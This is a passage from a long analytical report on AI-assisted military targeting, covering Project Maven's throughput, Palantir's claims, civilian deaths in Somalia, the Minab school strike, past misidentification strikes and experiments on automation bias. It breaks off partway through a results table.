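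Manson's numbers, as reported by GZERO Media, describe the system's capacity. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. A processed target is one that the software has worked on, even if nobody approved or struck it.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | American announcement, via Democracy Now! |
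| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck, with Grok contributing to the work | Sworn declaration, via Just Security |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Targets struck | CSIS |
| 11,000 by day 32 | Targets struck since the start | Trump administration, via Democracy Now! |
| Upwards of 13,000 by mid-May | Targets struck since the start | Stanley |
| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets the system could process | Manson, via GZERO Media |

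If Maven ran at full capacity while American forces hit 500 targets a day, nine out of ten processed targets went unstruck. People may have rejected most of them, or there may have been too few aircraft and missiles to strike them all, so the rest had to wait. According to The Independent, The Washington Post reported that Maven helps rank targets as well as find them. A commander who takes the top 500 targets from a ranked list chooses the cutoff but relies on the software's order.

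Palantir claims more than the Pentagon does. The company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a Bloomberg interview replayed by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for what he called "Gulf War II" had taken 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the war on Iran, one person planned twice as many targets in two weeks, and that American service members were becoming 50 times more productive than the enemy.

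Sankar's numbers don't support that multiple. Fifty people working for six months on 1,000 targets is 300 months of labour, and one person working for two weeks on 2,000 targets is half a month. That would be a gain of at least 1,200 times per target. Taken literally, his account would also mean that a person working 12 hours a day spent about five minutes on each target, including all the planning. Sankar sells the system and offered no records, so his claim is better evidence of how Palantir advertises Maven than of how long anyone spent on a target.

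### Who examines a target, and for how long

The United States has not published how long a person spends examining a target in Maven, though officials have published other times. In one statement, Stanley said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". He did not say how much of either time a person spent looking at evidence.

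Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes Central Command's commander, Admiral Cooper, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Like the Israeli army's similar assurance, this concerns approval and leaves open how anyone verified the target.

Manson's account of an army artillery targeter, which GZERO Media summarises, is the closest thing to testimony about the checking itself. The targeter was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. Eventually he was clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

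This is one soldier's account, told through a reporter and then through a television programme's summary. The summary omits the date, the place and whether he was in combat or on an exercise. It is also unclear what happened after he clicked "accept". If the click only moved an item onto a list for others to examine, the harm would depend on what they did next. If they assumed that he had already checked the item, nobody may have checked it.

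He had doubts about the system and lost them, presumably because the suggestions he checked had been good, so automation bias may also affect users who start out sceptical. Whether he trusted the system more than its accuracy warranted is unknown, because the summary doesn't give the number of wrong suggestions. But somebody who cannot see why the software flagged an object has little to check except the picture. He seems to have stopped questioning the suggestions on his own, unlike the Israeli officers who were ordered to accept Lavender's markings.

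Congress has not supplied the missing information. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* describes how little those legislators knew about AI in the war on Iran. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told the outlet he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes, but he did not say how long that person spends looking at a target.

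At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* for Military Times. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, hosted the hearing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the commission's page for the hearing, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Innovative Governance, and none from Central Command or Palantir.

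The hearing's written record relies heavily on evidence from other countries' wars. It includes Abraham's investigation of Lavender and the New York Times report on the drone at Zaporizhzhia, but no Pentagon document. The hearing therefore gave good reason to worry about Maven but produced no new measurement of it. The witnesses' argument doesn't depend on such a measurement, because they objected that approval alone is a weak safeguard, and Cooper's assurance covers only approval.

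Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and most of them require some form of human control. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. According to Just Security, none of the six sets a minimum time for examining a target or specifies how much information the reviewer must have. If Congress passed them as written, a targeter could comply with the rules on human control and still click "accept" as quickly as before, unless the system had marked the item as doubtful.

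### Accuracy on tanks and on people

In the best-known accuracy figures for Maven, which come from early testing, the system identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snowfall, according to Just Security, which reports all three figures but gives no year for the test. The figures don't describe the software that American forces used against Iran, but no newer public figures have replaced them, although the system now has more than 50,000 users.

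The test still helps show what kind of checking a person needs to do. If a set of pictures contains 100 tanks, a reviewer who only accepts or rejects the software's suggestions can find at most 60 of them. A reviewer who searches the pictures independently would find about 84, and the reviewer and software together could find about 94 if their mistakes were unrelated. They would probably find slightly fewer, because a tank under a net is hard for both to spot. Even so, pairing people with software adds most when people keep searching for themselves, which they are tempted to stop doing when given a queue of ready-made suggestions.

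The 60 percent figure, like the 70 percent claimed for Avengers, does not account for false detections. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that an AI system used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Early Maven would have failed that test on tanks. To protect civilians, the test would also have to count false detections, such as tractors that the software misidentifies as tanks.

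People are harder to classify. Manson told Democracy Now! that Maven's backers had hoped it would distinguish men, women and children. In one early case, Microsoft found the finer categories too difficult and cut them to two, people and vehicles. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on a shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the models sometimes had as few as three pixels. If a model labels someone only as a "person", the analyst must determine whether that person may lawfully be attacked. Manson stresses that the models have improved since.

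### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and the American news site The Intercept jointly examined what happened to civilians when Maven arrived in an earlier war, in Somalia. Each published a version of the analysis on 18 November 2026, The Intercept's under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Somalia's Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The United States had by then been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, in the country for over a decade.

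The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives the counts in the first three rows of the table. The last row is calculated by dividing those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
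| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars builds such counts from public reports, including local news and official statements. It calls the strikes alleged because the military has not confirmed all of them. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports that officials had confirmed 205 of the 276 American strikes and ground operations in Airwars's longer count for Donald Trump's first term. Reporters can seldom reach areas that al-Shabaab controls, so deaths may go unrecorded, and the group has reasons to call dead fighters civilians. Using minimum figures guards against exaggeration, but the counts can still miss deaths that were never reported.

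The military's numbers are far lower. In early 2020 Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur in April 2018. But The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, with at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded. The gap is partly due to who the military counts as a civilian. The Intercept (2019) described a case in which the military classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although that person was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab".

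In response to the 2026 analysis, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to deterring war and to protecting civilians if war comes. It did not dispute the counts or supply others. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

Much of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from a higher toll per strike.

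The higher toll may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in four even if the risk per strike had not changed.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The designation lifted the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes would likely produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without any software. A report carried by Truthout that same year already described strikes in Somalia as having doubled, and quoted an expert who could not see why. The increase had therefore begun before Maven could have caused it.

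Comparing longer periods weakens the case against Maven further. In the Airwars figures that Garowe Online reports, civilian deaths per action fell from 0.88 in the Bush and Obama years (at least 59 deaths in 67 actions) to 0.49 in Trump's first term (at least 134 in 276). This comparison is no cleaner a test, since Trump's term includes almost a year without Maven, and civilian deaths dropped steeply in 2020, after the two-year window ends. But whether deaths per action rose or fell should not depend so heavily on the years chosen.

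The number of strikes in Somalia has also changed more with the president than with the technology. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven remained in use under Biden, when American staff were using it to find launchers for Ukraine. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also used Airwars data. It linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

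This doesn't rule out a role for Maven. Looser rules allow more strikes, but somebody still has to find the targets, and finding more of them was one of Maven's purposes. The looser rules and Maven could have reinforced each other, and their introduction may share a cause. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which made it an easier place both to relax the rules and to try unproven software.

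According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. The Intercept doesn't apply those figures to Somalia. They may not hold there, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

The Intercept acknowledges that establishing AI's part in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It also says there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That is correct, but the missing information could hide an improvement as easily as a deterioration. The Somali figures are also a weak guide to Iran, because Maven in 2017 was mainly a tool for searching drone video, and the Somali campaign averaged about one strike every ten days before Maven arrived and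 one every five days after.

Manson's book ties Maven to one attack with civilian victims. Shabibi recounts that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection was correct, but the three men in the vehicle were on their way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed two of them, both farm labourers, and the third, a man named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim.

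## Investigations of strikes that hit the wrong people

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can question those who took part and compare what they believed with what was on their screens. The best-documented failure of a stored target in these wars is the American attack on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Official inquiries into attacks in Uruzgan, in Kabul and on an aid convoy in Gaza describe a different failure, in which people watched their victims on live video and still mistook them for enemies.

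### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first morning of the Iran war. The fullest account of how it became a target is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on accounts from officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. They described many small failures rather than one disastrous decision. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound, and the U.S. military still classified the site as a Guard facility.

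Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 175. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered an early Iranian total of 168 to 156 after a detailed investigation. He listed 120 pupils among the dead, 73 of them boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175 in March. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, a total of 182, but the 168 may be the early total for all the dead, repeated as a count of children. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because rescuers could not identify about 40 percent of the bodies at first.

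In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base formed one compound. Amnesty International found that a wall went up between them between 2013 and 2016, as Livingstone reported. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Images from December 2025, two months before the attack, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of CNN's reporting. The school also had its own website. A recent photograph would have been enough to discover the mistake without a live view.

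At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who drew up the target list. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Sources who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

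NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images of that age would date from about 2019, when the wall and the play markings were already there. The images may have been too coarse, or the sources may have meant that nothing on them labelled the building as a school. Officials may also have seen the wall and playground but not realised what they meant, because the file listed the site as a naval facility. In that case, newer images might not have prevented the strike.

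Commanders had reason to know the information was old. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises the account of CNN's sources, who said the targeting system carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Targets with these warnings needed a senior officer's approval before they could go on the list. Senior commanders approved some of them anyway, and two sources said they did so for "expediency".

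Before the war, staff had rushed to update thousands of records, starting with mobile targets and the sites most dangerous to American forces. This protected American crews, but some of the oldest information left was about buildings, even though the people using a building can change.

### What is known about Maven's part

Officials involved in the inquiry said the school's record was already misclassified when it went into Maven, and that the school then appeared among Maven's recommended targets for the first day. It is not publicly known whether the software or a person moved the site up the list, or whether a language model played any part.

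The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or contradictory intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that searches for information that would disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. The function has already caught some anomalies, so such a check might have helped at Minab.

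If staff approved the school as a target because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission, one of the two forms of automation bias. CNN's account is harder to explain that way, because commanders who override a warning are trusting the machine too little. Both accounts could be true if an analyst took the lack of a warning as reassurance and a senior officer knowingly accepted a whole group of old records. Without the full report, it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

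Within weeks of the attack, Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, called it "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates" in Livingstone's article. He said the main problem was how close the military site was to the school, not the AI. He had no inside knowledge of the attack, but later reporting supports him on the coordinates. The school's closeness to the base does not fully explain the strike, however, because the school site was itself on the target list.

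In 1999, long before Maven, a similar mistake led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Intelligence officers had placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old site. Outdated records can therefore lead to such a strike without AI. Software that assembles target lists faster can give commanders more of these records to review in a day, leaving less time to find the bad ones.

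Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. They included mapping the civilians around a target, but officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

No source reports how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Officials told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in past conflicts, took several minutes in Maven, but that figure covers preparing a list rather than reviewing a particular building.

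There is no report of anyone watching the school live. A watcher's chance of saving anyone after the first hit would have depended on the time between the missiles. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts it at about 40 minutes, which would have been long enough to see children outside and cancel another launch. A teacher quoted by Airwars remembered less than a minute. A munitions researcher quoted in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the strikes on the school and the base were simultaneous or nearly so. The shorter interval has better support, although one doctor recalled that the principal had time to move pupils to a prayer room and call parents before the next hit.

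### The unpublished American inquiry

Within days of the strike on an Iranian school, military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had reached that conclusion, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

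By September, the full report had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, sources said in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions that would force its release. The causes of the strike had still not been announced on 22 November, after the elections, according to a Russian summary of reporting in The Atlantic.

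Most information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame the software, the commanders or the staff cuts, depending on where they work. The claim about the old classification is better supported than the others, because several news organisations reported it and anyone can compare the satellite images.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a separate strike on the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. On Minab, the mission wrote that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The findings are not binding. Evidence that the building was a school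 had been publicly available for years, which supports the findings more strongly than the number of dead does.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, an American Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for about three and a half hours. American special forces were operating in a village in the area. They had intercepted radio talk that suggested Taliban fighters were gathering, so they already expected an attack when the vehicles appeared.

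The vehicles were carrying civilians. At one stop the crew saw the passengers praying and took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The crew searched the blurred picture for rifles and thought it found some. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The crew doubted them, and later exchanges referred instead to adolescents, whom the crew and the ground commander could more easily imagine as fighters.

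The vehicles had turned away from the American troops they were thought to be attacking. The ground commander, who relied on others' descriptions of the video, approved a strike, and helicopters fired missiles at the convoy. The crews stopped firing when they saw women in bright clothing.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, found that as many as 23 civilians had died. He blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew and command posts that had failed to analyse what they received. The Florida analysts had seen the most important fact in time and reported it, but they had no power to stop the attack, and their warning reached the commander through people who didn't believe it.

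### Kabul, August 2021

According to the Los Angeles Times report on Minab, a misidentification led to an attack in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed 10 civilians. Seven of them were children. American drones had followed the target, a white Toyota Corolla, for about eight hours.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts began following one after it stopped near a building they linked to the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. During the day he gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water into the car, and the people watching thought the containers held explosives. The missile hit him in the courtyard of his home, where his family had come out to meet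 him.

The American military's most senior officer first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks after the attack, after New York Times reporters traced Ahmadi's day and spoke to his colleagues. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law.

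Said also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought only someone looking for a child would have noticed. He recommended that a separate team challenge the assumptions of the people preparing such a strike. This is a sound recommendation, because the people closest to the decision had spent most of a day looking for a bomber by the time the child was visible.

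### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew watched an aid convoy run by the charity World Central Kitchen travel to a warehouse in central Gaza. The charity had arranged the route with the army. The crew saw a gunman on top of one of the trucks, and officers came to believe that Hamas fighters were with the convoy.

After the trucks had unloaded, the charity's staff drove away in three cars. According to the army's inquiry, an operator saw somebody carry a bag into one of the cars and mistook it for a rifle. The drone hit one car after another within about five minutes. Some of the people who survived the first explosion moved into another car, and a missile then hit that one too. All seven aid workers died. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's thermal camera did not show it in the dark.

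The inquiry called the attack a grave mistake caused by misidentification, decision-making errors and a breach of procedure. The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. The charity called for an independent investigation because it did not trust the army to examine its own failure. But even the army's account is damaging, because it describes officers who had been told of an aid convoy, were watching it, and attacked cars leaving it without establishing who was inside.

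The coordination plan said that aid workers would travel on by car, but this crucial information had not reached the people conducting the strike. They could have learned it by calling the office that had approved the route, but not by watching the three heat signatures on the dark road for longer.

### Why more watching can make an error worse

The table compares the four strikes. The observation times are approximate.

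| Strike | What people had in view | What they believed | What they missed or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | A stored record and old images, with no reported live view | The site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard | The wall, the playground, an analyst's note and warnings about old records |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Three vehicles on drone video for three and a half hours | Taliban fighters were preparing to attack | Reports of children and the vehicles' change of direction |
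| Kabul, 2021 | One car on drone video for eight hours | Its driver was preparing a bombing | Signs of ordinary aid work and a child near the car |
| Gaza, 2024 | An aid convoy and three cars on thermal video for part of an evening | Hamas fighters were in the cars | The convoy's agreed plan |

Much of what a drone camera shows is ambiguous. A man who puts a heavy container into a car may be carrying a bomb or water for his family. If the watchers count it as evidence of a bomb, they become more certain that he is a threat and are likely to interpret his next errand the same way. After eight hours they have a long list of suspicious acts, but each one looked suspicious only because of what they believed at the start. Someone who had watched only one hour of the same video might have had more doubts.

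Long observation helps when the watchers might see something they would accept as proof that they are wrong. The crew in Uruzgan saw such evidence when the vehicles turned away from the troops, but nobody had decided in advance that this would count against an attack. A rule set beforehand could have provided that check, as could a new viewer who had not heard about the radio talk and only had to describe who was in the vehicles.

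Automation bias at Minab would have worked differently. The staff who expected Maven to catch old data only had to assume that something else had checked it. They could have made this error without holding a strong belief about the building or looking at it for long. A longer, more careful look at a recent picture would probably have corrected the error, whereas in Kabul, watching more of the same video reinforced the mistake.

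The two biases can also occur in the same strike. An analyst who has read the database label "naval facility" may mistake a playground in a photograph for a parade ground, just as the warning about a white Corolla shaped what analysts saw in Kabul. For a stored target, it is therefore safer for someone to describe the site before reading its classification.

These four strikes cannot show which method fails more often. Investigators examined them because many civilians died or the victims were foreign aid workers, and because reporters and relatives kept asking questions. There is usually no public inquiry when a crew sees a child and calls off an attack, or when an analyst removes a school from a list, and there is seldom one when a mistake kills one farmer on an empty road. Calculating error rates would require the total number of strikes of each kind and a check of a random sample, including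 strikes that everyone believed had gone well.

### Kherson, where operators could see civilians

A clear view of the target does not protect civilians from an operator who means to hit them. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in the Ukrainian city of Kherson that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. The researchers interviewed 59 people and analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military.

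Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment in September 2024 when a drone followed her for nearly 300 metres. A video shows her swerving for at least 13 seconds before the drone drops an explosive beside her. She survived with wounds to her neck, leg and rib. In eight of the cases they examined, researchers matched witnesses' accounts with footage posted online and concluded from the videos that the operators knew what they were attacking.

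Some strikes in the city may have been mistakes. Human Rights Watch advises Ukraine to make military vehicles easier to tell from civilian ones and to give emergency workers protective gear that does not look like army equipment. But mistaken identity cannot explain the attack on Pavlenko. Russian-linked channels also published maps of "red zones" where they said Russian forces would attack any moving vehicle, a rule that gives operators no reason to check who is driving.

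### The thin record of Ukrainian mistakes

Much less is known about civilians whom Ukrainian drone crews have hit by mistake. No published Ukrainian inquiry appears to trace a misidentification from the first sighting to the strike, as McHale and Said did for American attacks. United Nations monitors counted roughly 3,000 civilians killed or injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. About a tenth of these casualties were in Russian-occupied territory, where Ukrainian drones probably caused most of them. The count does not separate mistaken identity from deliberate attacks or from harm to people near a real target, and the monitors have little access to the occupied areas.

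Friendly fire by Ukrainian forces is no better documented. Lyuba Shipovich claims that Delta has reduced it, which implies that crews had been hitting their own troops, but she described no cases. Armies at war rarely disclose such incidents.

The limited record is therefore weak evidence that Ukrainian crews rarely make mistakes. They usually have a live view of the target, but so did the crews who hit the wrong people in Uruzgan, Kabul and Gaza. The Ukrainian crews' recordings probably contain much of the evidence needed to establish how often they make mistakes. Human Rights Watch recommends that all governments keep complete flight logs and give investigators access to them.

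## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's advice

Before the attack on the Minab school, some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch out-of-date records. No inquiry can establish what they would have decided without Maven. In an experiment, researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them a machine's answer, and see whether they change their minds. The researchers also know the right answer, whereas after a real strike it often remains uncertain. But nobody's life depends on the answer in an experiment, and the task may take only a few minutes.

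### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to join such an experiment. All were taking a required course in international relations, and 236 completed the task for a small bonus on their mark. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

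Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the harder rounds, one of the features was completely hidden.

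After answering, a participant usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time, but participants did not know this.

The researchers based their main comparison only on the easier rounds in which the algorithm gave advice, because the picture in those rounds contained enough information to catch a mistake. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

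The study also gives higher estimates, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They are higher mainly because the regression leaves out rounds with correct advice, where following the advice could not lead to this error. About half of the 516 cadet rounds were of this kind. Twenty errors in the remaining 258 or so rounds would be 7.8 percent, close to the adjusted estimate.

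Even the rounds with wrong advice include people who could not have made the error, because they had already chosen the wrong answer that the algorithm then gave. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, the share of people with a correct answer who gave it up would be higher still.

| Rounds counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Public who followed wrong advice |
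|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice after a correct first answer, rough estimate | 10% | 35% |

The last row is uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit. It still comes closest to what an army would want to know, which is how often a person who has correctly recognised a civilian would reverse that judgement on a machine's advice.

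Cadets appeared to reject correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, but these figures are probably misleading. Based on the number of rounds, they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with the algorithm's advice, and only about half of those rounds had correct advice. If so, participants declined to switch in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, which makes sense only if most of them had already given the right answer and kept it.

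Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. They also report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. To support that comparison, they would need to count people as averse to the algorithm only if their first answer was wrong and they refused a correction.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

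Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 such errors. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted estimates do not overlap, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets learn about AI and decisions with serious consequences. They scored higher than the public on knowledge of AI and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. But neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted errors in the regression, and the cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment. The cadets may have been more motivated, or more used to looking carefully at military equipment.

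Practice scores did not predict errors either, which seems to count against the idea that cadets were just better at recognising aircraft. But this result is hard to interpret because people who are good at the task start with more correct answers to give up, which may hide that they are less likely to give up each one.

The two surveys also took place three years apart. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues think the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. This is a good argument that the gap did not affect how well people identified aircraft, but it is weaker for their willingness to trust an algorithm, which may have changed a great deal in those years.

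Cadets also switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference (6.5 and 6.1 percent). The study's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the conditions than as absolute levels.

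Describing an adviser as "extensively tested" made cadets rely on it more, although it was wrong as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues regard this sensitivity to testing as a sign of good judgement, and in general a well-tested system does deserve more trust. An officer told by a ministry or manufacturer that a system has performed well may react as the cadets did, and would also need to know whether the testing involved similar targets.

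Because the results for algorithms and people were nearly equal, some of what the study counts as automation bias may be ordinary willingness to take advice. If so, replacing the software with a human analyst who was wrong just as often might prevent few errors.

### Whether a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, first gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. The samples represented all adults in seven countries and urban adults in Russia and China. The 702 people in the West Point comparison come from this survey.

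Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. To test this, they built one index from questions about knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

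The results roughly followed the predicted pattern. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching after an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle of the index and fell to 16 percent at the top.

But these percentages include every switch, even those that corrected a mistake. The rise from 20 to 25 percent therefore shows that people with a little background in AI followed advice more often, but not that they made more errors.

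The participants also had good reason to take advice. On average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and the adviser had supposedly been trained extensively.

The estimate of 16 percent at the top of the curve depends on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

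There is better evidence that a stronger AI background helps people choose which advice to follow. When participants who had done poorly in practice switched their answers after an algorithm's advice, the switch was an improvement about half the time for those with little AI background and nearly 70 percent of the time for those with a lot. However, the later study found no link between AI background and following wrong advice. It remains plausible that a little knowledge is dangerous, but that is not a strong reason to withhold a short course on AI from soldiers who would otherwise get none.

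### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a different task. They tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Participants imagined controlling an armed drone. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take the decision seriously.

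In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the place as containing either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

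The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. It did not actually examine the pictures, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whether the participant was right or wrong.

| | Students in the laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
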